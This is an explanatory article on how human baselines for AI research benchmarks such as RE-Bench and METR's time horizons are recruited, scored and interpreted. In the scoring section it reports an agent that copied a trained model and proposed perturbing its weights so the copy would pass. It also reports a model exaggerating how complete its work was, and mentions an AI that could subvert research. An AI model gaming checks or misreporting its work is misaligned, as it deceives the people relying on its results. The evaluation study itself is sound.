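# Human baselines for AI research tasks, and whether AI companies should compete on their engineers' scores

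## What is a human baseline, and why compare AI agents with engineers?

A human baseline is a measured or estimated human result on a task, used as the reference for an AI model's result on the same task. AI testers use baselines in many fields. When the task is building AI models, they compare the model being tested with machine learning engineers and researchers, some of whom work for the companies that make such models. Companies use these comparisons in advertising and to decide whether a model has become dangerous, so it matters who the people were, how long they had and what the number measures.

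The AI in the comparison is usually an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line and a code editor, to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. AI research tasks come from the work of building AI models. Examples include speeding up training code, fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on new data) and replicating the results of a published paper. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Chan and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test software engineering and few test the choice of what to work on.

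### One task: making training code faster

RE-Bench is a benchmark of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. In one task, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster. The original script takes 300 seconds, and a human-written solution takes 94 seconds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document released with that model in February, reports that the model's version takes 47 seconds.

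The NanoGPT speedrun gives a fair idea of what engineers do to such a script. It is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality, on eight high-end graphics processors, in as little time as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the contest's history in April. In under two years, 36 contributors had set 77 successive records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of them switched the code to a newly released software library and gained 30%. Another contributed Muon, a new optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the model's internal numbers), which developers of far larger models later adopted. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the total speedup. The work therefore mixes tidying up with invention, and it is impossible to tell from a faster time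 alone which of the two produced it.

### Why a raw score means little

An agent's score of 0.6 on a benchmark could be the share of tests its code passed, an error rate, or a position on a scale the benchmark's designers made up. Even when the unit is clear, a reader can't tell from the number whether a good engineer would get 0.3 or 0.95 in an afternoon.

Designers often deal with the problem of units by reporting a normalised score, on which the starting solution counts as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. An agent that scores 0.6 has covered 60% of the distance between the two. This helps, but less than it seems to, because the size of an agent's lead still depends on whether one compares seconds saved or running times. On the fine-tuning script, the human-written solution cut the running time from 300 seconds to 94, and the Gemini agent cut it to 47. The agent saved 1.23 times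 as many seconds (253 against 206), but its running time was half as long, and Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human-normalised baseline.

The reference solution is also just one solution, and it doesn't show whether a typical specialist would find it in a day, in a week, or not at all. Only attempts by other people can show that, and these are surprisingly scarce. In July, METR (2026) noted that most of the good benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms report no human baseline, or only a score at 8 or 40 hours.

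A human baseline also depends on who is tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. That is a sensible standard for general mental abilities, but on the fine-tuning script it would produce a baseline close to zero, because most adults do not program. A baseline for AI research tasks should keep the equal conditions, but it has to come from people who could plausibly do the job.

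### Four kinds of human reference

The human number beside an agent's score can come from any of four places:

- A recruited expert attempts the task while someone records the result. METR's RE-Bench trials of 2024 worked this way.
- A company's own staff or job applicants attempt it. Tristan Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes a hiring test at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which over 1,000 candidates have optimised code for a simulated AI chip.
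- Someone estimates how long a person would need. From interviews with two prolific speedrun contributors, METR arrived at about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed.
- Somebody has already published a human result or record, such as the speedrun's 1.43 minutes.

A baseliner is a person who attempts a benchmark task so that the result can serve as a human baseline. The main advantage of recruiting baseliners is that the tester controls the conditions and sees the failures as well as the successes. But people with the right skills are expensive to hire for a day's test. Companies get results more cheaply from their own engineers and from job applicants, but outsiders seldom learn much about how those scores are distributed or who took the test.

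Estimates cost the least and are the least reliable. METR calls its own figure highly uncertain. Its only evidence was the two interviews and an AI model's reading of recent contributions, which suggested a roughly similar amount of work. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, and any error in the hours changes the price proportionally. Human working time, measured or estimated, is also the unit for a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

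Published records have the most effort behind them. METR values the speedrun because people have worked on improving the result for months or years, and the work behind each step can be roughly estimated. But records include only the ideas that succeeded, and a time from one machine may not hold on another. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce the improvements behind 19 of the speedrun's records, first reran the human records on the same hardware that the agents' solutions would use. The 94-second fine-tuning script is like a record in that it is a single good result, with no ordinary results to compare it with.

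Now that engineers work with AI, a tester has to decide whether baseliners may use it. If they may, the result is an AI-assisted baseline, which includes any uplift (the change in people's speed or output when they work with AI). Chan and colleagues would like people alone, AI alone and mixed teams to attempt the same tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people are still adding something, though what they add depends on how the team divides the work.

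The agent's score needs as much explanation as the human one. Testers can let an agent make several separate attempts and count only the best, a method called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget. With bad prompts, a model can lose to an engineer it would beat with a better set-up.

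### Beating the median, beating the best, replacing the expert

News that an agent "beats human experts" may amount to any of three claims, and they need quite different evidence.

One human baseline is the median expert. Suppose eleven engineers each spend a day on the fine-tuning script, and their final times range from 80 to 280 seconds, with a median of 150. An agent that reaches 120 seconds has beaten the median, which means that more than half of the qualified people who tried did worse. Another eleven similar engineers would probably have a median near 150 too, so the claim is fairly stable.

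A claim to have beaten the best expert is much less stable, because the best time depends on how many people tried. With a hundred engineers instead of eleven, the fastest would very likely finish in under 80 seconds, while the median time would hardly change. "Better than anyone we tested" is therefore a much stronger claim after a thousand attempts than after five.

The speedrun shows that this claim can be true in an odd, literal sense. Each new record beats every earlier human time by definition, and four of the 77 credit an AI agent alongside a human, so agents have already helped to beat the best. But each record builds on code that others have already made very fast, and a small improvement is enough to set one. METR judged all four AI contributions shallow or moderate, and added that recent human ones looked much the same. One of the agents found a setting that the compiled code had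 been silently ignoring, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed runs came before these successes, or how closely a human steered them.

Whether an agent can replace the expert depends on the whole job, which includes a great deal that no single task covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of the company's automated AI research tasks. Yet it also judges Mythos 5.1 "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Staff who had used the model in their daily work found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. Those habits could waste a lot of other people's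 time in a research project that runs for weeks, but they do little harm on a task like the fine-tuning script, where timing the script immediately exposes a false claim of speed.

Anthropic did not run the automated tasks on Mythos 5.1 because they had reached saturation, meaning that models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, so it no longer separates strong models or puts an upper bound on their ability. In February, Google DeepMind had treated beating a human solution and replacing a researcher as separate matters. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on the human-normalised scale of RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for the previous model, but Google DeepMind still placed it below the level that would trigger an alert about automated AI research. The 47-second script alone establishes none of the three claims. The agent beat one human-written solution, which is a weaker finding than it sounds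 until we know how other engineers do on the same script.

### Why AI research tasks get special attention

An AI model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which then produce further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel, day and night. A shortage of processors or difficulty fitting AI into real work could slow the loop, but Chan and colleagues find at least some acceleration plausible. They also worry about oversight, because researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to catch errors in it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes related dangers. Malicious groups could develop dangerous AI with less skill, an untrusted AI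 assistant could quietly subvert the research it helps with, and progress could be too fast for institutions to respond to. A large lead in automated research could also concentrate economic power or unsettle relations between states.

Several companies have therefore written AI research into their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind sets one of its thresholds at a model that could take over all the work of any Google research team whose job is to make AI more capable, for about the same total cost. Judging whether a model has reached that threshold means comparing it with Google's own staff, so a survey of the general public or a baseline from students would be useless. This is the main reason to compare agents with working engineers, especially those at the leading AI companies.

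### Two meanings of competing on engineers' scores

The question whether AI companies should compete on their engineers' scores has two readings, and the answer need not be the same for both.

Companies can compete on their engineers' scores through advertising. One company announces that its new model has outscored its engineers, and rivals feel pressure to announce the same. Anthropic came close to this in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* when it stated that the model had scored higher on the hiring test than any human candidate ever. That comparison was with applicants, though dozens of those who took the test now work at the company. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on AI research benchmarks voluntarily, for marketing and recruiting, but warn that weak results may go unpublished. If so, readers who see only announcements will overestimate the models.

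The question can also be about disclosure. Several companies would give the same AI research tasks to their own engineers under the same rules, publish the human scores, and compete for the highest. Readers could then compare a model's score with those of people who build such models for a living. Chan and colleagues propose something similar, though they do not ask for staff scores on shared tasks. They want companies to track how many AI researchers they employ and how those researchers' performance is distributed, with salaries or research computing budgets as possible proxies.

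A company that wants its model to look impressive gains from a weak human result, because the gap looks bigger. If it competed on its engineers' skill instead, it would want the human result to be as high as possible, and would have an incentive to give its engineers time, good equipment and practice, and to enter only the best of them.

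## How are human experts recruited, tested and scored?

METR's RE-Bench is a good case to follow from start to finish, because METR handled both sides of the comparison, the people and the agents. It released the benchmark in November 2024. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Bench*, describe 71 attempts by 61 experts, with eight hours for each attempt, on seven tasks. They knew of no earlier test of AI research ability that was highly realistic and also compared agents directly with people. Much of the detail about the people comes from a co-author, Neev Parikh, who explained the trials that December in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*

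### Seven tasks with room at both ends

A task can't distinguish good engineers from poor ones if they all score zero or all get full marks. METR therefore looked for problems on which a competent person makes progress fairly quickly but still has room to improve when the eight hours run out. It also wanted to limit costs, so every task can run on six graphics processors or fewer, and one runs on a laptop. METR avoided problems whose solutions are widely available online, since a model could have memorised them in training.

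| Task | What the participant does | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Rewrites a small low-level program for a graphics processor so that it computes the same function faster | Running time |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speeds up a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| Scaling law experiment | Trains small models and predicts the best design for a larger one | Loss |
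| Restricted architecture | Builds a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Loss |
| Fix embedding | Repairs a language model that has a corrupted component | Loss |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Trains a small, old model to answer questions better | Win rate |
| Rust scaffolding | Writes prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Win rate |

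Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Win rate measures how often the participant's model beats a reference model. In the GPT-2 task, for instance, a larger model compares the participant's model's answers with a baseline set and picks the ones it rates higher.

In the embedding task, for example, the participant has to repair a language model. A language model begins by looking up each word, or piece of a word, in a large table of numbers called the embedding. METR has shuffled this table, so the numbers for "dog" may now belong to some other word. The participant knows that the table is corrupt but not how, and also has a smaller model whose table is intact. They try to get the larger model's loss on a collection of web text as low as possible. If they realise that the entries have only swapped places, they can restore the original order and recover all of the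 lost performance. Otherwise, they can try stretching the smaller model's table to fit the larger model and training from there.

Parikh admitted that this task and the restricted-architecture task are somewhat contrived. No company needs a language model that avoids division, but METR included the restriction because the usual tricks don't work under it, so participants have to invent something. The scaling law experiment is much closer to daily work at a leading AI company. Participants may only train models that use up to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and from those they have to predict the best design for a model that uses five times as many and the loss it would reach. Companies make the same kind of prediction for far larger models, because they can't afford to repeat their biggest training runs until they find good settings.

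### Where the experts came from

METR recruited most of its baseliners from among its staff's professional contacts (including people who had worked at leading AI companies), graduate students from top PhD programmes, and applicants for its machine learning engineering jobs. It screened the applicants with several easier tests before they attempted a task late in the hiring process. For the others, it relied on what it knew of their experience. METR did not require a doctorate, which seems right, since Parikh said that very strong engineers at the leading companies often never went to graduate school.

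METR then matched people to tasks by experience. Somebody who had done a lot of fine-tuning, for example, got a fine-tuning task. The 61 people made 71 attempts in total, so at least 51 of them made only one.

Matching experts to tasks raises the human baseline, which is appropriate if the question is whether an agent can do a specialist's work. The typical baseliner attempted only the task that suited them best, while the agent attempts all seven, including those it is bad at. The human average across the seven tasks therefore describes a team of specialists. A single engineer who had to do all seven would probably score lower, and a company that tested equally good people without matching them to tasks would get a weaker baseline.

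According to Parikh, the best performers generally came from METR's professional network, while baseliners hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tended to do slightly worse. Recruitment can therefore change the baseline even if the test stays the same. If professional contacts average 0.9 on a task and everyone else averages 0.6, a sample with equal numbers of each averages 0.75, and a sample that is three-quarters contacts averages about 0.83. An agent that scores 0.8 would beat the first average and fall short of the second, though both samples consist of qualified people recruited honestly.

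Parikh acknowledged that METR did not reach the best people in the world. Some of them worked at the leading AI companies and were unavailable. Others, such as an exceptional graphics-processor programmer at the chip maker Nvidia, might have been outside the networks METR could recruit from. Parikh suspected that the agents would rank lower if the sample included these people. This is one of the better arguments for having AI companies test their own staff, since they employ many of the engineers whom an outside tester can't hire.

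### Eight hours with the agent's tools

Baseliners usually worked their eight hours in one stretch, though some spread them out. METR gave people and agents the same environment and rules. Both started from a working solution that left a lot to improve. Both could also run the scoring tool during the attempt, although the scaling law experiment keeps the agent's score hidden. Immediate feedback helps a lot, because an engineer can try an idea and drop it a few minutes later.

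Participants could also search the web and use AI chatbots, so METR collected an AI-assisted baseline, with the chatbots available in late 2024. METR thought this was the fair comparison because the agents also had web access, at least on most tasks. The agents hardly used it, whereas people spent much of their first hour or two reading.

METR did not control or measure how much AI help participants got, which is the weak point of these tests. Parikh said participants used their own subscriptions and METR set no limits, so their use of chatbots may have ranged from constant to none. METR made no screen recordings because some participants might have disliked being watched, sensitive information could have appeared on screen, and it wanted people to perform at their best without worrying about either. It did ask them to log their scores and sometimes to write down their ideas. But these records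 are not comparable to an agent's transcript, which readers can go through command by command, so nobody can work out afterwards how much the chatbots helped or what went wrong in a particular failed attempt.

The baseliners earned $855 on average, about $107 an hour for an eight-hour attempt. An average eight-hour agent run cost $123 in fees for the AI model, about a seventh as much. Neither amount includes the graphics processors. The agent run used 29 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and produced half a million. At the average rate, all 71 human attempts come to roughly $61,000. That is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that trains large models, so the payments alone don't explain why such baselines are scarce. Finding the people and getting a whole day of their time is harder. Leading AI companies pay their engineers well above $107 an hour, so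 few of those engineers would take the work for the money.

Besides pay, METR's job applicants had a strong reason to keep working even in the seventh hour, because the attempt was part of the hiring process. Graduate students and friends of the organisation may have been just as motivated, or may have stopped trying once their result looked respectable. Low effort lowers the baseline just as lack of skill does, and the two can't be told apart from the final score.

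### From a raw result to a normalised score

Running times, losses and win rates have different units, so METR converted each result into a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

The fine-tuning script from earlier has a starting time of 300 seconds and a reference time of 94. An engineer who reduces the time to 197 seconds has a normalised score of (197 − 300) ÷ (94 − 300), or 0.5. An engineer who beats the reference scores above 1. The minus signs cancel, so the same formula works whether lower or higher numbers are better.

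The task's designer, usually something of an expert in the area, writes the reference solution. Parikh said that designers spent a few days, perhaps a week, on their solutions and read up on the best techniques first. A score of 1 therefore means matching a solution that took considerably more effort than a baseliner could put in. It does not represent the average expert's performance, even though companies describe such scores as "human-normalised".

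The scale also depends on how hard the designer of the reference solution tried. If the designer had stopped at 150 seconds instead of 94, an engineer who reached 120 seconds would score 1.2 and beat the reference. Against the real reference, the same work scores 0.87. When a benchmark averages seven tasks, one weak reference solution can raise everyone's average.

The score also depends on the raw unit. If the unit is seconds, a script that finished instantly would score only 1.46, because only 300 seconds can be saved and the reference already saves 206. A designer could equally well take the logarithm of each time before applying the formula, so that halving the time always earns the same credit. A time of 168 seconds would then score 0.5, instead of 197 seconds, and the 47 seconds that Google DeepMind reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 1.60 instead of 1.23.

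Equal steps on the scale don't take equal effort either. METR put easy improvements into each task so that early work would show up in the score. Going from 0 to 0.3 may take one obvious fix, while going from 0.9 to 1.2 may take an idea that the designer didn't come up with in a week. Someone who doubles their score has usually done more than twice as well, and a small difference in averages near the top can reflect a large difference in skill.

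Finally, a scoring tool can miss cheating. On the fine-tuning script, the tool compares the finished model with a properly trained one and accepts it if their internal numbers differ by less than a set amount. One agent saw that it could copy the properly trained model and skip the training. It then proposed changing a few of the numbers at random so that the copy would look trained. METR had done nothing to encourage this and counted it as cheating. An automatic score would have shown a very large speedup, so somebody has to read the winning solutions, from agents and engineers alike, before anyone announces a result.

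### What the trials found in 2024

The expert improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts (about 58 of the 71) and matched or beat the reference solution in 24% (about 17). Seventeen is a respectable number, since the designers had spent days on their solutions. More surprisingly, in 13 attempts, someone METR considered an expert spent a working day on a task chosen to suit them and made no measurable improvement.

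The comparison with agents depended on the time allowed. Wijk and colleagues found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Nobody worked for 32 hours, though. The human score at that budget is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different engineers, and the agents' scores at the longer budgets are also the best of several shorter runs.

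The agents led early because people achieved very little in the first two hours, while they were reading the code and looking up methods. An agent would write a solution within minutes, test it and collect the easy points, but later it often got stuck repeating its first approach. In 2024, a company could have cited a real result to claim that its agent was four times better than human experts at AI research, although the test behind that result ended when the engineers had barely finished reading.

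According to The Cognitive Revolution, agents using versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview scored roughly between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts' eight-hour results. On the kernel task, however, o1-preview produced the best solution of any participant, human or AI. A METR staff member later studied all the solutions, combined their ideas and produced a faster one. So the best result from a handful of experts on a given day was some way short of what a person could do with more time and other people's work to build on.

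METR put relatively little work into elicitation and strongly expected better set-ups to raise the agents' scores. It also missed some of the best engineers, whose results would have raised the human scores. These limitations bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

The sample is also small. Seventy-one attempts over seven tasks is about ten per task, so one more strong engineer can change the share who reach the reference on a task by about ten percentage points. METR calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the attempts it had and measuring how much the result varies. This gives a fair idea of how much luck affected the results among the people METR recruited, but it can't show how other people would have done or what would have happened on other tasks. Parikh himself said that seven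 tasks is not many.

### Newer models, same engineers

Google DeepMind reused the human results from METR's original trials when it tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It left out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks, which need internet access, and ran the other five. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, or 32 hours per task. To get a stable score, Google DeepMind made 24 runs, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. For the scaling law experiment it used the average score instead, because an agent that can't see its scores can't pick its best attempt.

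Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling law experiment and the fine-tuning script, and about the same on the other three tasks. Its overall average was 1.04, slightly better than the designers' reference solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better three months later, with 1.27. Only about a quarter of the expert attempts in 2024 had done as well as the reference solutions. An expert's score comes from a single eight-hour attempt at one task, whereas a model's average uses the best of 16 shorter attempts at most of its tasks, so these results don't show that the models beat three-quarters of experts. Still, the change since 2024 is large. Parikh had said that he would not be very surprised if agents matched the experts on an eight-hour budget during 2025.

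In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gave no new RE-Bench score. The company judged that this smaller model had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to its safety framework, so it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. That assessment therefore still depended partly on results from 61 people tested in 2024 with that year's chatbots.

The age of the human results matters because the participants used AI assistance. Engineers who repeated the trials today would have far better assistants, and some would hand most of the work to an agent. Their scores would very likely be higher, so the old baseline probably makes new models look too strong relative to engineers as they work now. It makes models look too weak relative to unaided people, because the 2024 participants had at least some help. A tester could fix this by running a new group of engineers every year or so and recording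 the tools they used. A full set would cost about $61,000 in fees, which any company whose models are worth testing could afford.

### How other human baselines compare

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines across AI testing. They turned the framework into a checklist and used it to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that, although people often claim a model is "super-human", the usual methods of collecting human results are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between human and model performance.

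They distinguish two faults. A baseline can be poor because the tester chose unsuitable people or gave them bad conditions. A sound baseline can also be of little use to outsiders if the tester published one number and no description, because they can't tell it from a careless one.

RE-Bench does well on documentation and on most of the basic conditions. It reports how many people took part, what kinds of places they came from, how long they had, what they earned on average and what tools they could use. Engineers and agents attempted the same tasks with the same scoring, and METR reported uncertainty as well as averages. METR also disclosed that one recruitment group did better than another.

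RE-Bench's sample is weaker. METR recruited the people it could get, and about ten attempts per task is too few to support confident statements about a single task. Because METR assigned tasks by expertise, a difference in human scores between two tasks may come from the tasks or from the people who did them. METR also didn't control the use of chatbots, so the human scores reflect an unknown amount of AI help. The results are still useful because a fourfold or twofold gap is large enough to remain despite a good deal of error in the sample, but the human lead at eight hours is too narrow to rely on.

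An attempt to standardise the reporting is under way in a neighbouring field. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a list of what a company should disclose when it tests a model for dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Two of the eight authors work at METR. They complain that companies describe models as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were, and sometimes omit a human comparison where one would be highly relevant. If a company uses a human baseline, STREAM requires it to give:

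- who the people were and how the company recruited them
- statistics on how they performed, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how the company elicited their performance

A company without a human baseline has to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. If publishing the details would help an attacker, an independent third party can see them and publish a statement in the report instead.

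McCaslin and colleagues say that it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to AI self-improvement, and the human-baseline items could carry over to AI research tasks almost unchanged. The request to report differences between the human and AI tests would be especially useful, because a company would have to disclose, for example, that its engineers had one attempt and its agent had 16. However, STREAM only covers reporting. A company could use a weak baseline, such as five tired interns, and still satisfy every human-baseline item by describing it accurately, though readers would then know who had been tested.

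*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' spring 2025 reports against STREAM and found noticeable gaps. Example test questions and detailed descriptions of elicitation were among the weaker areas across the industry. Longer reports don't necessarily solve the problem. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model released in October 2026, was 217 pages long. The newsletter thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that readers couldn't tell what many of the scores meant, and that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that the new one always won.

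## How is the difficulty of a task turned into human hours?

RE-Bench gives everyone the same eight hours and compares their scores. METR's best-known measurement instead fixes what counts as success on a task and records how long people take to achieve it. METR then uses these times to work out a time horizon for each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method, partly because benchmark scores are hard to compare. A score of 60% on one benchmark has no fixed relation to 60% on another, and models soon saturate both. Hours of human work can, in principle, cover everything from a three-second choice to a month-long project.

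### From human times to a model's horizon

Several engineers make timed attempts at each task. Suppose three of them succeed, after 30, 60 and 120 minutes. METR combines the times with a geometric mean, multiplying them together (216,000) and taking the cube root. The result is 60 minutes, so the task counts as one hour long. An ordinary average would give 70 minutes, because the slowest time pulls it up. In a geometric mean, a time twice as long as usual exactly cancels out one half as long.

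The model then attempts every task about eight times. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so a model that does most of the work and then makes a mistake gets no credit. If a task has a continuous score, METR has to choose a pass mark. For example, it counts the RE-Bench tasks as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score of the people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

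METR now has a human time for every task and the model's success rate on it. It fits a logistic curve to these results, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time.

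When β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes should then succeed in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 67% on 30-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks, 20% on four-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon in the original study, came close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

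A model with a one-hour horizon cannot reliably do everything an engineer does in an hour. In the example, it fails a third of the time on half-hour tasks. Such a model also tends to solve some hour-long tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than each about half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If every run were independent and had the chance of success that the curve predicts, all of a model's runs at the same task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. They actually had the same outcome 83% of the time.

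The model's own working time doesn't affect its horizon, so a task that takes people an hour counts as an hour whether the model spends five minutes or five hours on it.

METR uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty. On its software tasks, the models' average success rate falls fairly steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, and this relationship accounts for about 83% of the variation in success rate. But human time doesn't always reflect how hard a task is for a computer, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, human time predicted poorly whether a model would succeed.

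Kwa and colleagues also plotted each model's horizon against its release date. They found that horizons had doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, since 2019.

### HCAST and its baseliners

The original study used 170 tasks. Seven came from RE-Bench, and 66 were very short exercises, each lasting between one second and 30, that METR wrote so that it could test older models. The other 97 came mainly from HCAST, METR's large collection of tasks that range from about a minute to about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues give examples at different lengths:

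| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing graphics-processor code, with a target of 30 times faster |

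According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the full HCAST collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks. The tasks cover machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. A time horizon therefore mostly measures software work, including AI research tasks.

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. Unlike in the RE-Bench trials, METR recorded their screens and audio, and it discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. HCAST times are therefore much closer than RE-Bench scores to measuring how fast people work without AI.

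Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth another $25 to $150 an hour. One bonus rewarded success and grew with the time spent, and another went to the baseliner who finished a task fastest. METR says this arrangement pushes its times towards the lower end of what people need. Few engineers work under such incentives all day, so tasks at a given horizon would probably take them longer in ordinary working hours.

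About 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks produced 286 successful times that METR could use. These covered 76 tasks, an average of fewer than four times per task. METR had no successful baseline for the remaining 21 tasks, so it estimated the human time from the length of similar tasks and informal trial runs. Across all three sets, the study drew on more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work. That is a very large effort by the standards of AI testing, but the length of an individual task still depends on three or four people's times or on an estimate.

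### Whose hours are they?

Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results depend on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small for any single task, but the bias would probably make models look weaker. If METR's peers are faster than typical programmers, their recorded times are shorter, and a model that solves the same tasks gets a shorter horizon.

How well the person knows the code has a much larger effect. METR compared how long outside contractors and the maintainers who look after its code took to fix a small set of problems in its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They had the skills, but the maintainers remembered earlier bugs, knew where to look and knew what kind of repair METR would accept.

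This makes a great difference to a horizon stated in hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. These are outsiders' hours, because HCAST times come from people who are new to the task. If the same gap applied to all of METR's tasks, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes in maintainer time, with no change in the model's results.

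METR justifies using outsiders' hours by defining human time as how long a task would take someone with the right expertise but no knowledge of that particular task. An agent usually hasn't seen the code before either. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on the maintainers' problems and found that the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. So contractor hours seem better for predicting what an agent can do.

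These hours are a much worse unit for judging what an agent would add inside an AI company, because the company's engineers spend most of their time on code and experiments they know well. An agent that can do a contractor's full day of work might save such an engineer an hour. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If a company published how long its own engineers took on the same tasks, readers could see how much faster they were than the contractors.

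METR also replies that its trend matters more than its individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues argue that if the trend continues, within a decade agents will be able to complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the absolute figures are wrong by a factor of ten. This argument holds if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. With METR's more recent estimate of a 131-day doubling time, any milestone would arrive about ten months later if horizons were overestimated by a factor of 5, and about a year and a half later if they were overestimated by a factor of 18.

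### Failed attempts

METR counts every failure by a model, but it uses only the successful human attempts to set a task's length. Suppose four engineers attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 6. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3 hours, so METR would call this a three-hour task, even though half the engineers worked twice that long without finishing. A model that solves the task gets credit for three hours of work when it arguably deserves more.

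METR can also apply its calculation to the baseliners, treating their failures like a model's. Their 50% horizon is then about 1.5 hours, although they had up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this would mean that a skilled professional fails at most two-hour tasks. METR has played the result down because, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports, the participants had little incentive to complete long tasks. Someone paid mainly by the hour may do better to abandon a difficult problem and start another. This explanation is plausible, but poor motivation could also have slowed down the people who did finish.

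The same essay, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that even flawed human results are a better comparison than a fixed 50%, since people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. It proposes defining a model's horizon as the task length at which the model and the baseliners succeed equally often. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Its author warned against taking the number seriously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* explains how much the result depends on the human data. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

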